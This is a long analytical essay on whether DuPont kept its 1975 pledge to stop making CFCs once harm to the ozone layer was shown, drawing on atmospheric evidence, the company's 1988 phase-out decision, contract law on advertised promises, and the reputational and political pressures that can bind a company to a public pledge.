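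The panel found that the satellite trend was wrong. The instrument's calibration plate had degraded in orbit, and earlier analysts had misjudged how fast. The panel recalibrated the satellite data against ground stations and got an ozone loss of 2 to 3 per cent between 1978 and 1985, some of it due to a fall in solar activity. This supports those who had been cautious, since even a direct measurement of harm had turned out to be much too high.

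Ground stations showed a loss of ozone even after the panel had allowed for the solar cycle and other natural variation. Between latitudes 30 and 64 degrees north, an area that includes most of the United States and Europe, annual average ozone fell by 1.7 to 3.0 per cent from 1969 to 1986. In winter it fell by 2.3 to 6.2 per cent, more than the 0.8 to 2.0 per cent the models had predicted. If the models had been right, the panel might have been unable to distinguish much of the loss from natural variation, and DuPont could have kept saying that nobody had measured any harm.

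The panel concluded that the weight of evidence "strongly indicates" that man-made chlorine was mainly responsible for the ozone loss over Antarctica. It was less certain about the northern hemisphere, where most people live, and said the changes there "may be due wholly, or in part" to trace gases, chiefly CFCs. On the strictest reading of the measurement standard, DuPont could still have disputed this evidence, but Heckert called the findings "important new information" that justified the company's reversal, according to the Los Angeles Times.

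### Why measured harm comes late

Latency makes the measurement standard expensive, and a simple model shows how expensive. Treat the atmosphere as a single box. Let B be the amount of CFCs in it, E the amount released each year, and τ the average number of years that a molecule survives. Each year people add E and sunlight destroys a fraction 1/τ of what is there:

dB/dt = E − B/τ

The amount in the box stays steady only when releases equal removals, that is, when E = B/τ. In 1986 EPA officials said that the only way to stop chlorine building up was an immediate cut of 85 per cent in CFC production, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. In the model this means that sunlight was removing only 15 per cent as much as factories were adding:

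B₀/τ = 0.15E

where B₀ is the amount in the atmosphere at the time. Now suppose that nobody cuts anything and emissions simply stay flat. The amount rises until removals catch up with releases, which happens at

B = Eτ = B₀/0.15 ≈ 6.7 B₀

Flat emissions therefore lead to nearly seven times as much CFC in the air. The speed depends on the lifetime:

B(t) = B₀ (6.7 − 5.7 e^(−t/τ))

With a lifetime of 75 years, which 1981 models used for CFC-11, the burden grows to 1.7 times its starting level after 10 years, 2.6 times after 25 and 3.8 times after 50. After 25 years, the burden is 3.6 times its starting level with a 40-year lifetime and 1.9 times with a 150-year lifetime.

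If a company waits for proof and then stops all production at once, the atmospheric burden declines by the factor e^(−t/τ). With a lifetime τ of 75 years, it takes about 40 years to undo the effect of a ten-year wait and about 72 years to undo that of a 25-year wait.

The model is crude. It leaves out the years that CFCs take to reach the stratosphere, which make the delay longer, and it treats several gases with different lifetimes as one. Most importantly, it tracks CFCs and not ozone, and the two do not necessarily change together. The main disagreement in 1986 was over how much ozone would be lost as chlorine rose. Steed and McFarland's proposal to hold production at its existing level is the flat-emissions case, and DuPont did not deny that chlorine would go on accumulating. It relied on models in which even a large increase in chlorine reduced ozone by only a few per cent, because gains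 at some altitudes offset losses at others. The ozone hole was evidence that those models could fail badly once chlorine was high enough.

The "early warning" that the manufacturers offered in 1981 has the same defect. In 1975 the task force estimated that past releases had destroyed 0.5 to 1 per cent of the ozone, and that the loss would grow to between 1.3 and 3 per cent even if all releases stopped immediately. By that estimate, most of the loss from past releases was still to come, so a 2 per cent loss, once detected, would be only part of the eventual loss.

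By 1991, with the CFC phase-out under way, NOAA, the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, was reporting statistically significant ozone losses at middle and high latitudes in every season and in both hemispheres. Depletion continued to worsen through the 1990s, according to *The Skeptics vs. the Ozone Hole*, and in 2002 the World Meteorological Organization expected the Antarctic hole to last until about 2050.

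### Innocent until proven guilty

The chemical industry accused the task force of prejudging the case and argued that CFCs must be presumed innocent until proven guilty. The argument had some merit. CFCs had replaced refrigerants that poisoned people, and some of the alternatives in spray cans were flammable, so a mistaken ban would also do harm. By Schulz's count, chemists were inventing some 250,000 new compounds a year, and it would be easy to make a plausible case that many of them were harmful. The task force agreed that officials should be very cautious about acting on "relatively unsupported hypotheses".

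Its reply was that CFCs differed from the hazards for which people had developed this habit of thought. With food poisoning or an unguarded machine, the injury follows quickly, and an official can wait for the first injuries and then act. Harm from CFCs would come decades later, and waiting to measure it might mean waiting until much of it was done. The task force drew two further consequences from the delay:

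1. Public concern is a poor guide to the risk, because nobody can yet see the effects.
2. The people who benefit are not the people who bear the risk. Users of spray cans in 1975 would be only some of those exposed in 10 to 40 years, and almost none of those exposed in 100.

It concluded that once there was "reasonable assurance" that the effects would occur, officials should treat future harm as if it were happening now. This keeps the presumption of innocence but lowers the standard of evidence needed to overturn it, on the grounds that the two possible mistakes are so unequal. A government can lift a mistaken ban in a year, at a real cost to manufacturers and their customers, but it cannot recover CFCs already released.

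Schulz accepted the reasoning but thought the task force had not followed it through. The task force had recommended waiting for the Academy's study, which would review existing literature and produce no new data. He guessed the delay was a compromise between agencies.

He also showed how much the answer depends on why somebody asks the question. In a lawsuit over a mining company's dumping of asbestos-bearing waste into Lake Superior, the judge appointed Arnold Brown, a Mayo Clinic pathologist, as an impartial expert. Brown testified that as a scientist he did not think the evidence of danger met a rigorous statistical standard, but that as a doctor he would say the fibres should not be in the drinking water. Schulz argued that courts should not borrow the scientist's standard, because scientists never regard a theory as finally proved. If Schulz was right, science does not supply the "definitive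 information" that DuPont wanted in 1975, at least if the words are taken literally.

By 1986, after twelve years of answering demands for more research, Rowland had come to a similar view. He told Paul Brodeur of the *New Yorker* that under the industry's approach "credible evidence becomes impossible to achieve". *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the source notes to a book on climate denial, quotes the interview. Rowland expected companies to keep asking for time to investigate further, a tactic he called "studying the problem to death".

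He was nearly right about the measurement standard as it stood in 1975, when the smallest ozone loss scientists could detect was larger than the loss they expected in 50 years. But "impossible" was too strong, because better statistics had made detection feasible by 1981 and the Ozone Trends Panel detected a loss in 1988. His complaint is more accurate about the forecast standard. The Academy forecast serious loss twice in the 1970s, and DuPont did not treat either forecast as credible evidence under its pledge.

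### DuPont as judge of its own condition

Several outside bodies could have decided whether the evidence was good enough. The Academy reviewed it repeatedly, the task force represented more than a dozen federal agencies and offices, and EPA had its own scientists. DuPont never agreed to accept any of their verdicts. In testimony in 2007, DuPont said it had acted in 1988 on the scientific consensus in the panel's report "and our evaluation of that science", and described its decision as voluntary and unilateral. That description fits the pledge, because the company wrote the condition, interpreted it and decided when it had been met.

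DuPont's evaluation was at least informed. Its statisticians carried out one of the three 1981 trend studies, and their result agreed with those of the two universities, so there is no sign that they skewed it. The membership list of the Ozone Trends Panel shows that McFarland was the only member from a chemical company. He also worked on the panel's chapter on total ozone, which produced the key figures, in a group that Rowland chaired.

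Because McFarland sat on the panel, DuPont's management could hear about the evidence from an employee they trusted, and could hardly dismiss it afterwards as the work of activists. His membership also makes the company's timing harder to explain. The panel and its outside reviewers met on 27–29 January 1988 to go over the results, so he probably knew the main findings about five weeks before Heckert told the senators that DuPont would not stop making CFCs.

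## The senators' letter of 1988 and whether DuPont kept its promise

On 22 February 1988 three US senators wrote to DuPont and challenged it to keep its pledge. Robert Stafford, a Vermont Republican, instigated the letter, and Max Baucus, a Montana Democrat, and Dave Durenberger, a Minnesota Republican, joined him. Scientists had traced the ozone hole to chlorine the previous autumn. The Senate was about to approve the Montreal Protocol, which passed unanimously in March, according to NJIT, and Congress was considering bills that would cut American CFC emissions further than the treaty did. The Los Angeles Times reported that people generally saw the letter as an embarrassment for DuPont, which prided itself on its environmental reputation.

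### Heckert's refusal

Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman, replied on 4 March. He repeated the pledge and tied it to an older company policy of not making a product unless people could make, use and dispose of it safely. But he told the senators that the time to act had not come, writing that scientific evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" and that there was "no available measure of the contribution of CFCs to any observed ozone change". Greenpeace's *Du Pont* prints a long extract from the reply. Greenpeace was hostile to the company, but the Los Angeles Times had quoted the sentence about emission reductions in March 1988, so the extract is probably accurate. Smith (1998), in a study of the ethics of DuPont's conduct, adds that the company called severe cutbacks "unwarranted, counterproductive and irresponsible".

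The pledge depended on whether CFCs threatened health, but Heckert addressed whether the evidence called for dramatic cuts. He could give the same answer to both questions only because DuPont still held its 1986 view that only growth in emissions was dangerous. He also asked for more than the "reputable evidence" of a hazard that DuPont had required in 1975. He now wanted a measurement of how much of the observed ozone loss CFCs had caused.

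His position was also awkward because he held that the evidence did not call for dramatic reductions, yet DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol, which imposed a 50 per cent cut. DuPont probably saw the treaty as a precaution, which a company can support without admitting that its product does harm. It had called limits on emissions "prudent" in 1986. But that would mean DuPont accepted a 50 per cent cut on evidence that it considered too weak to trigger its own pledge.

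### Twenty days in March

On 15 March, eleven days after Heckert's letter, the Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere. Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, who had carried out DuPont's 1986 review, recommended to the director of the Freon division that the company cut back production. Restoring the stratosphere would require ending CFC production almost entirely. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, senior management agreed in less than a week.

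DuPont announced the decision on Thursday 24 March. Heckert wrote again to the three senators, and the company sent a statement to EPA and several members of Congress. DuPont set "as its goal an orderly transition to the total phase-out" of the most damaging CFCs. Company officials said that the senators' letter had not affected the decision. They visited several senators that day to explain the new policy, but the Los Angeles Times noted that Stafford was not among them.

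DuPont now argued that even the Montreal Protocol was too weak, though three weeks earlier it had seen no need for dramatic reductions. It projected that under the treaty the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century, even if countries completed the cuts in five years instead of ten. The company was using a century-long forecast to justify ending production, after treating forecasts as grounds for more research for most of the previous 14 years.

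DuPont's position changed more than the evidence did. The panel had measured an ozone loss over populated countries but was cautious about the cause. On 4 March Heckert had said there was no measure of how much CFCs contributed to ozone loss, and on 24 March he still had none for Europe and North America. DuPont had therefore received better evidence and also lowered its standard for that evidence. If it had applied the lower standard on 4 March, the Antarctic findings would have been a strong reason to agree to the senators' request.

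Nothing changed at the plants, because DuPont had no new refrigerant to sell and customers went on ordering the old ones. Mike Harris of ICI, a large British producer, did not think the announcement was much of a shift, since it had been "quite clear" that fully halogenated CFCs would eventually disappear.

The reaction in Washington was warmer. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council said "a late conversion is better than no conversion at all". Baucus called it "a very responsible move" and told DuPont to press its competitors to follow. One Senate aide said CFCs were "finished".

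### Four meanings of "stop production"

DuPont had now accepted that CFC production should end, but it had not stopped. Whether it was keeping the pledge depends on what "stop production" meant, and DuPont had never defined it. There are at least four reasonable readings:

- **An immediate stop.** The company closes its CFC plants as soon as the evidence meets the condition.
- **A stop by a fixed date.** It names a date that outsiders can check, and meets it.
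- **A stop when substitutes exist.** It goes on supplying each use until customers have something to replace the CFC.
- **Support for a law that stops everyone.** It presses governments to end production by all companies, and stops when its competitors do.

The 1975 wording is best read as a promise to stop immediately. DuPont did not mention a schedule, customers' needs or other producers. A reader of the advertisement in 1975 might still have allowed the company a few months to wind down its plants, and perhaps longer for refrigeration.

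DuPont did not stop immediately. It went on making CFCs for seven years and nine months after the announcement. The world made 2.28 billion pounds in 1985, and DuPont's share was about a quarter, or some 570 million pounds a year. In a passage Smith quotes, the company reported that it had cut production of CFCs for sale by 75 per cent since 1986 and would continue production in 1995. If output fell steadily to that level, DuPont made roughly 2.5 billion pounds between the announcement and the end of 1995, a little more than the whole world made in 1985.

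An immediate stop would have caused real trouble, though. Manufacturers used CFCs in all 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers made in the United States in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Most vehicle air conditioning also depended on them, including the cooling in trucks that carried fresh food across the country. Users owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that needed topping up with CFCs. DuPont supplied about half the American market, so its competitors could not have replaced it quickly. Even the phase-out announcement made large customers worry about supply. DuPont warned that if CFCs ended before alternatives were ready, owners might have to redesign airtight buildings to let in breezes.

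These objections are strong for refrigeration but weak for other uses. DuPont had already introduced substitutes for the CFCs used to blow some foam packaging and clean some electronic circuits, and home air conditioners already ran on CFC-22, which does far less damage to ozone. If DuPont took its pledge to stop seriously, it could have refused in 1988 to sell CFCs to customers who had an alternative and explained why refrigeration would take longer. The 1978 spray ban had similarly separated essential from non-essential uses.

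A shutdown by DuPont might also have helped the ozone layer less than the company's share of production suggested. If DuPont had closed all its plants and nobody had replaced the output, world production would have fallen by about a quarter, far short of the 85 per cent cut that EPA officials thought necessary. Competitors with spare capacity would probably have replaced some of that output, though the treaty's 1989 freeze would have limited how much. But DuPont's pledge to stop its own production did not depend on what other companies did.

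### Why substitutes were five years away

DuPont's best argument against stopping sooner was that it had nothing to sell in place of CFC-11 and CFC-12 for refrigeration. Its main hope was HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine and so cannot destroy ozone the way CFCs do. Steed said that testing the possible replacements for toxicity and building plants to make them would take five years.

The tests were a real obstacle because a slight change in one of these molecules can greatly change how poisonous it is. DuPont had recently put a promising replacement for a CFC solvent into a two-year safety test, but before the test ended the compound proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. DuPont's biologists offered to finish the test but told the company not to count on the compound. If HFC-134a had failed in the same way, DuPont might have had to start again.

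But DuPont had known since the 1970s that it might need substitutes. Smith's chronology, which draws on a Harvard Business School case, records spending on them in three stages:

1. From 1974 the company spent $3 million to $4 million a year. By the late 1970s its scientists had found several replacements, but all were too toxic or too expensive.
2. In the early 1980s, as forecasts of ozone loss fell, it spent nothing. DuPont put its effort into cutting the cost of making CFCs, so that it would be the cheapest American producer.
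3. After the discovery of the ozone hole it spent $5 million. Only in 1988, after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, did research spending in the Freon business reach the company's average as a share of sales. By 1993 DuPont had invested more than $500 million in alternatives.

Heckert later defended the early-1980s gap. Substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive", he wrote, and no customer would pay more while cheap CFCs were on sale. This is convincing as an account of the market, since Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont expected the new compounds to sell for five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12.

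It is a less convincing explanation of why DuPont stopped the research. A company can test a product for toxicity before there is a market for it, and toxicity testing was one of the two things that took so long after 1988. If DuPont had finished the tests by 1985, it would mainly have had to build the plants. Continued research would therefore have shortened the wait, but the plants would still have taken years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

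In 1975 DuPont said it was "prepared to stop production", which can mean willing or ready. Whatever DuPont was willing to do in 1988, it was not ready, and this was partly its own doing. A promise to act if something happens means little if the company lets its ability to act lapse while the question is still open. The fall in the forecasts made it reasonable for DuPont to spend less on substitutes in the early 1980s, but not to stop spending while the pledge stood. *Making of the Ozone Hole* (Abbotts 1990), a book review in the magazine Multinational Monitor, makes the same criticism of the whole industry. The industry cited the lack of substitutes as a reason for delay after abandoning the research that would have produced them.

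DuPont's five-year estimate was about right. The company said in its 1993 annual report that the world's largest HFC-134a plant, at Corpus Christi in Texas, had started up the previous autumn. But existing refrigerators and cars couldn't use the new compound without changes to the equipment, so the substitute reading also has two versions. If a substitute exists once factories can make the chemical, DuPont should have stopped in about 1993. If it exists only once customers' equipment can use it, the wait could last as long as the old equipment did. DuPont took the second version, which gave it more time, and said it would stop immediately if "substitute products and equipment were broadly available".

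### DuPont's end dates, 1988 to 1995

DuPont's announcement had lacked a date, but later in 1988 Glas committed the company to a total phase-out by the turn of the century in his article *Du Pont's position on CFCs*. The table compares each date DuPont gave with what the Montreal Protocol required at the time.

| When DuPont spoke | DuPont's end date | Treaty requirement at the time |
|---|---|---|
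| 24 March 1988 | None | Half of 1986 production from 1998 |
| Later in 1988 | About 2000 | Half of 1986 production from 1998 |
| October 1991 | 1996 | End of production by 2000 |
| March 1993 | End of 1994 | End of production by 1 January 1996 |
| By January 1994 | End of 1995, for refrigerants | End of production by 1 January 1996 |

DuPont was ahead of the treaty on every line but the last, where the dates are the same. It was also ahead of the US government at first. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), EPA administrator Lee Thomas did not call for a complete phase-out until September 1988, six months after DuPont did.

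In January 1990, DuPont testified that a proposal in Congress to bring the phase-out forward to 1 July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". The quotation comes from the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that credits it to a House committee report. In October 1991, DuPont chose 1996 as its own phase-out date.

The warning may have been honest, since demand for CFCs fell faster than DuPont had expected. Makers of aerosols and foams dropped them quickly. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, without waiting for DuPont to develop a new solvent. But the company's estimates of what its customers could bear were too pessimistic, and the whole timetable had rested on such estimates since 1988.

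DuPont missed its 1994 date because the government asked for one more year of refrigerants. Roberts reported that the company could make up to 84 million pounds in 1995, about 15 per cent of its estimated output ten years earlier, but intended to make only enough to fill orders. Kathleen Forte, a DuPont spokeswoman, said the company had set the 1994 date because it expected that customers would no longer want CFCs by then. Bob Bittner, an engineer at the supermarket chain Giant Food, compared the government's request to slamming a moving car into reverse.

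Smith is not persuaded by this defence. She points out that governments' considered position was to phase CFCs out, and that requests from customers and officials suited a company with paid-off plants. Her criticism is fair for most of the period but not for 1995. DuPont had little reason to ask for the extension, because it had announced an earlier phase-out date than the law required and had spent more than $500 million on alternatives it wanted to sell. But a regulator's request in 1993 cannot excuse production in 1989, before any regulator had asked.

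Smith also writes, without giving a source, that DuPont was still producing CFCs in 1996, in smaller quantities. This may be true, because the Protocol still allowed production for essential uses and some production to supply developing countries after ordinary production for developed countries had ended.

The 1975 pledge had no geographical limit, since CFCs do the same damage wherever people release them. But in a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* on 27 April 1992, DuPont said it would stop selling CFCs "as soon as possible" only in the "US and other developed countries". Greenpeace, which quotes the advertisement, accused the company of moving an obsolete product to poorer customers. DuPont's policy followed the treaty, which set a later deadline for developing countries. These countries had done little to cause the problem and had less money to solve it, which is a good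 reason for the treaty to allow later use. It is a weaker reason for DuPont to keep selling CFCs after accepting that they harm health, because the 1975 pledge made no exception for poorer buyers.

### Supporting a law that stops everyone

DuPont's conduct after March 1988 fits the fourth reading best. The company urged other producers to join it and called on governments to ratify the Montreal Protocol quickly and begin the review that could tighten it. In 1991 its executives took new findings from Arctic research flights to EPA's administrator and encouraged him to speed up the American timetable. President George H. W. Bush later announced that the United States would stop production by the end of 1995.

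DuPont's record before 1988 is much worse. It had opposed EPA's 1980 proposal, and in the talks that led to the Protocol it wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while EPA wanted ten. It also preferred a weaker treaty to stricter American law. Even after 1988 it supported strict rules only for the compounds it had decided to stop making. It planned to meet up to 40 per cent of future CFC demand with HCFCs, substitutes that still contain some chlorine. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs, DuPont told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready. Congress limited HCFCs anyway in 1990, and by 1991 DuPont had accepted regulation of the most damaging ones.

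The fourth reading is the weakest of the four as an interpretation of the 1975 pledge, because DuPont did not promise to support regulation and made the pledge while asking Congress to hold off. There is still a good argument for it on the merits, since ozone depletion is a global problem and a treaty that ends everyone's production does far more than one company closing its plants.

### What the critics and DuPont made of it

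Smith gives the fullest case that DuPont broke its word. She analyses its decisions with Potter's Box, a method that separates the facts, loyalties, moral reasoning and general beliefs about the world behind a decision. She concludes that DuPont's policy was consistent only if its aim was to maximise returns to shareholders. She argues that the pledge gave DuPont credibility and delayed regulation, and that when the evidence of harm arrived, the company kept its plants running because they still made money. She thinks this damaged legislators' trust in what companies tell them.

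CFCs mattered little to DuPont financially, which helps her argument. They were about 2 per cent of its sales, and the company said in its 1992 environmental report that ending production "would have no meaningful impact on our financial results". DuPont meant this as proof that it was not producing CFCs for the money, but it also means the company could have afforded to keep its promise.

Smith's chronology is less reliable. She argues that DuPont undermined Heckert's refusal by lobbying for faster phase-outs at the same time. Her evidence is a congressional hearing in July 1990, at which a speaker recalled DuPont calling the Protocol inadequate "not much more than about a year ago". That remark refers to the period after the March announcement. When Heckert refused, DuPont was defending the treaty's 50 per cent cut and not asking for more. Smith also treats the ozone hole of 1985 as the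 proof that should have triggered the pledge, but scientists did not establish its cause until late 1987. If DuPont broke its promise, it did so from the winter of 1987 to 1988 by a strict standard of evidence, or from the 1970s by a lenient one, and Smith's date fits neither standard.

She sensibly proposes that DuPont should have developed objective standards of proof, published them, and committed to stopping CFC production once the evidence met them. *What Can Be Learned From Du Pont and The Freon Ban* (Mullin, 2002) returned to the case in the same journal four years later.

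Abbotts called the 1988 announcement mostly a public relations ploy with "no teeth", because DuPont had set no timetable and offered to halt production only when alternatives were available. He described the announcement accurately, since nobody could have penalised DuPont for missing a date it had not given or for deciding that a substitute wasn't good enough. By the time he wrote, in March 1990, the company had named the year 2000, a target it could still have dropped. But the criticism was wrong as a forecast, because DuPont stopped about four years before the date it had set in 1988.

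The company's own account leaves out the years of refusal. McFarland (2007) told a House committee, in *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D*, that DuPont committed to the phase-out more than two years before governments agreed to one in London. That is true, and DuPont can fairly be proud of it, but he did not mention the 1975 pledge or Heckert's letter of 4 March. He also praised DuPont for committing itself "unilaterally", although in the early 1990s, when it was defending continued production, the company had told its shareholders and the public that "a unilateral decision to cease production" would be irresponsible.

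## How a public pledge can bind a company

In March 1988 DuPont refused to act on its pledge and then, twenty days later, announced a phase-out. No court or regulator ordered it to do either. But a public pledge can also constrain a company that is under no orders, and there are four ways this can happen:

- Law: a court or regulator makes the company keep its word, or pay for breaking it.
- Reputation: customers, investors or officials treat the company worse after it breaks its word.
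- Company rules: managers and staff treat the pledge as policy, and plan and budget for it.
- Politics: critics and legislators quote the pledge to demand something they would otherwise have found harder to win.

### Commitment and cheap talk

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by limiting their own choices. If a general burns the bridge behind his army, the enemy knows that the army can't retreat and may give way. A person can also keep an option open but make it expensive, for example by leaving money with a third party who will pay it out if he breaks his word. Either way, others believe him because of what he now stands to lose.

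Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make and abandon without penalty. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such statements can still inform a listener, as long as the speaker and listener want roughly the same thing. For example, two drivers who agree by telephone to keep left have no reason to lie. The more the speaker's and listener's interests conflict, the less the listener can learn.

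DuPont and its regulators both wanted CFCs to stay on sale if they were harmless, but their interests conflicted if CFCs were harmful, at least while DuPont had no substitute to sell. In 1975 DuPont stood to benefit from saying it was prepared to stop whether or not it meant it, so a regulator could learn little from the pledge alone. DuPont could have made it harder for itself to continue by putting money in trust or agreeing in advance to accept the National Academy of Sciences' verdict. It did neither, so any penalty for refusing to stop depended on what other people later chose to do.

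### When an advertisement is a legal promise

The leading English case on promises in advertisements is *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, which the Court of Appeal decided in December 1892. The company sold a ball whose fumes people inhaled to ward off illness. It advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using the ball three times a day for two weeks. Mrs Carlill followed the directions, caught influenza and claimed the money. The judges rejected all of the company's several defences.

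| The company's defence | The judges' answer | Would the defence have worked for DuPont? |
|---|---|---|
| The advertisement was only sales talk | The company had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity | Possibly, since DuPont deposited nothing |
| The wording was too vague | A court can find a reasonable meaning | Less likely |
| Nobody can make a contract with the whole world | An offer to everyone becomes a contract with each person who meets its terms | No |
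| Mrs Carlill gave nothing in return | She took trouble at the company's request, and use of the balls helped sales | Yes |

For a pledge like DuPont's, the most relevant part of Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co. (1893) is how the court handled vague terms. It was unclear how long after using the smoke ball a customer could still claim. Lord Justice Lindley thought a court could settle this by asking a chemist what was in the ball and a physician how long the ingredients would protect someone. A court could similarly have asked atmospheric scientists what counted as "reputable evidence" of ozone depletion. Lord Justice Bowen added that judges should read an advertisement as the public would understand it. He also said that an extravagant promise binds like any other, since an advertiser who makes such promises presumably does so "because it pays him to make them".

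DuPont's pledge would have failed as a contract because the company didn't ask readers of the *New York Times* to do anything in exchange for its promise to stop. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, by contrast, the company asked people to use its product as directed, and Mrs Carlill did. Even if a reader had got round this problem, the court would have had to order DuPont to close its plants, a much bigger step than ordering a company to pay £100. Lord Justice Bowen also described the smoke ball offer as open only until the advertiser retracted it, so DuPont could have withdrawn its pledge at any time.

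American courts are stricter about definiteness. According to LexPlug's *Leonard v. Pepsico*, a study aid for law students, an advertisement is an offer only if it is clear, definite and explicit and leaves nothing open for negotiation. The case came from a television commercial for a promotion in which customers exchanged points from Pepsi drinks for merchandise. The commercial included a Harrier military jet, and a viewer sued to get one. In 1999 Judge Kimba Wood ruled for PepsiCo without a trial. The appeal ruling, available on FindLaw, lists her three grounds: the commercial was not an offer of goods, no objective person could have thought it really offered a jet, and the alleged contract did not meet New York's requirement for a written agreement.

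DuPont's advertisement was clearly serious. But the pledge set no deadline and named no one to judge the evidence, so it would probably also have failed the American test for whether an advertisement binds a company.

### Other legal routes

Under promissory estoppel, an American court may enforce a promise made without a bargain if the speaker should have expected somebody to rely on it, somebody did, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. This doctrine suits DuPont's pledge better than contract law does, because DuPont plainly wanted officials to rely on the pledge when deciding how fast to act. But it is hard to find anyone who relied on it and suffered as a result. The customers who relied most on DuPont needed it to keep making CFCs. If the Natural Resources Defense Council had withdrawn its 1974 petition because of the pledge, it would have had an argument, but there is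 no sign that it did. The agencies banned most CFC sprays in 1978 without waiting for DuPont.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A broken promise is not automatically deceptive, because the company may have meant it at the time. But the FTC has pursued companies that broke promises in their privacy policies while customers were still relying on them. In 1975 DuPont could have pointed to its work on substitutes to show that it meant its pledge. A new advertisement saying that it was "prepared" to stop would have been harder to defend from the early 1980s, when it was spending nothing on substitutes. Heckert restated the pledge in 1988, but in a letter to senators, which is not consumer advertising.

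Securities law covers false statements that would matter to someone buying or selling shares. Courts usually dismiss claims based on aspirational statements, such as a company's being "committed to safety", because a reasonable investor would not rely on anything so general. Since 1995 a federal statute has also protected forward-looking statements that carry adequate warnings. DuPont's pledge was more specific, but securities law is a poor fit for it because that law deals with investors' losses. Breaking the pledge kept CFC revenue coming in, and according to Smith, DuPont's CFC strategy did not hurt its share price. Investors would have had more to complain about if DuPont had honored the pledge by stopping CFC production without warning.

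DuPont's pledge was probably not legally binding. It might have been if the company had put it in a signed agreement with a regulator that set a penalty for breaking it.

### Reputation

The senators' letter embarrassed DuPont. But embarrassment affects a company's decisions only if somebody acts on it, and most of the people who could have punished DuPont had little reason to.

DuPont's remaining CFC customers, mainly manufacturers of refrigerators, air conditioners and foams, wanted the supply to continue. Consumers had shown in 1975 that they could hurt CFC makers by avoiding spray cans. But by 1988 the spray ban had removed most of that market in the United States, and few people would give up a refrigerator over a pledge DuPont had made in a newspaper thirteen years earlier. Shareholders did not object either. Smith reports that in 1991 DuPont rejected a shareholder proposal to sign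 the Valdez Principles, a set of environmental commitments.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) cites polls showing that favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990, and that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another. If DuPont broke its pledge, the whole industry would share the blame, which makes the penalty for any one company smaller. King and Lenox point out that this effect is weaker for the largest firms, and they use DuPont as an example of a company with so much at stake that it benefits from protecting the industry's reputation even if others don't help.

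Keeping a pledge can also hurt a company's reputation. According to Smith, the other members of the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy felt betrayed when DuPont abandoned their common position. DuPont had been more careful in 1986, when, Maxwell and Briscoe report, it waited for the Alliance to announce a change of policy before revealing its own.

DuPont's most important audience was officials and legislators. Shapiro's strategy was to make DuPont a company that Washington could work with, and a reputation for breaking promises to Congress would have made that harder. Smith argues that a company with a record of inconsistency loses credibility and has fewer options later. This is plausible, though she gives no example of an official who refused to deal with DuPont because of the pledge.

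### Company rules

A pledge can also bind a company through its own staff. If managers take it seriously, they assign someone to check whether the condition has been met, have planners work out what stopping would involve, and budget for it. An employee who thinks the evidence is good enough can then cite company policy instead of arguing from conscience.

DuPont had part of what it needed to make its pledge binding in 1976, when Ward described the search for substitutes as a contingency plan. The plan lapsed in the early 1980s. Staff turnover does not explain this well, since Heckert was already a senior vice-president in 1976. When Steed and McFarland reviewed the science in 1986, they asked what growth in production would do to the ozone layer. Maxwell and Briscoe do not describe anyone in that review asking whether the condition in DuPont's pledge had been met. Heckert linked the pledge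 to an older product safety policy in his letter of 4 March, so he knew how it was supposed to fit into company policy, but there is little evidence that the pledge worked as a rule before then.

### Politics

A public pledge lets critics ask why a company won't meet the standard it chose for itself, so they don't have to persuade legislators that their own standard is right. The three senators used DuPont's pledge this way in 1988. They also had power that a newspaper reader lacked, because Baucus was about to hold hearings on the subject.

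DuPont gave much the same pledge in congressional testimony as in its advertisement, which made the pledge easier for legislators to use. Smith argues that members of Congress expect companies to tell the truth at hearings and to honour the commitments they make there. A company that makes a pledge to a committee is therefore making it to people who may later regulate its business.

The pledge constrained DuPont most clearly when senators quoted it to Heckert, who had to answer them and could not easily disown it. But political pressure of this kind is unreliable, because legislators quote a pledge when the issue is already in the news. There was little such pressure in the early 1980s.

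### The argument and its three premises

The claim that public pledges bind companies even without a court depends on three premises:

1. Refusing to keep the pledge costs the company something.
2. Outsiders can see that the trigger has been met.
3. The cost of refusing is greater than the cost of stopping.

These can be combined in one inequality. Let q be the chance that outsiders judge the trigger met, R the penalty the company then suffers if it refuses, C the cost of stopping and S the gain from selling substitutes. A company that refuses expects to lose q × R. A company that stops loses C but gains S, so its net loss is C − S. It stops if

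q × R > C − S

For example, take the invented numbers R = 50, C = 100 and S = 60. Stopping costs 100 − 60 = 40. If q = 0.5, refusing costs 0.5 × 50 = 25, so the company refuses. If q = 0.9, refusing costs 45 and the company stops. The company changes its mind at q = 40/50 = 0.8. With the same R and C, other values of S give:

| Gain from substitutes (S) | Net cost of stopping (C − S) | Company stops if q is above |
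|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Never stops |
| 40 | 60 | Never stops |
| 55 | 45 | 0.9 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

A company with no substitute to sell may refuse to honor such a pledge even if everyone agrees that harm has been shown. That is why DuPont's decision to stop funding its search for CFC substitutes mattered so much. By letting work on a substitute lapse, a company can make its pledge unenforceable without publicly breaking it.

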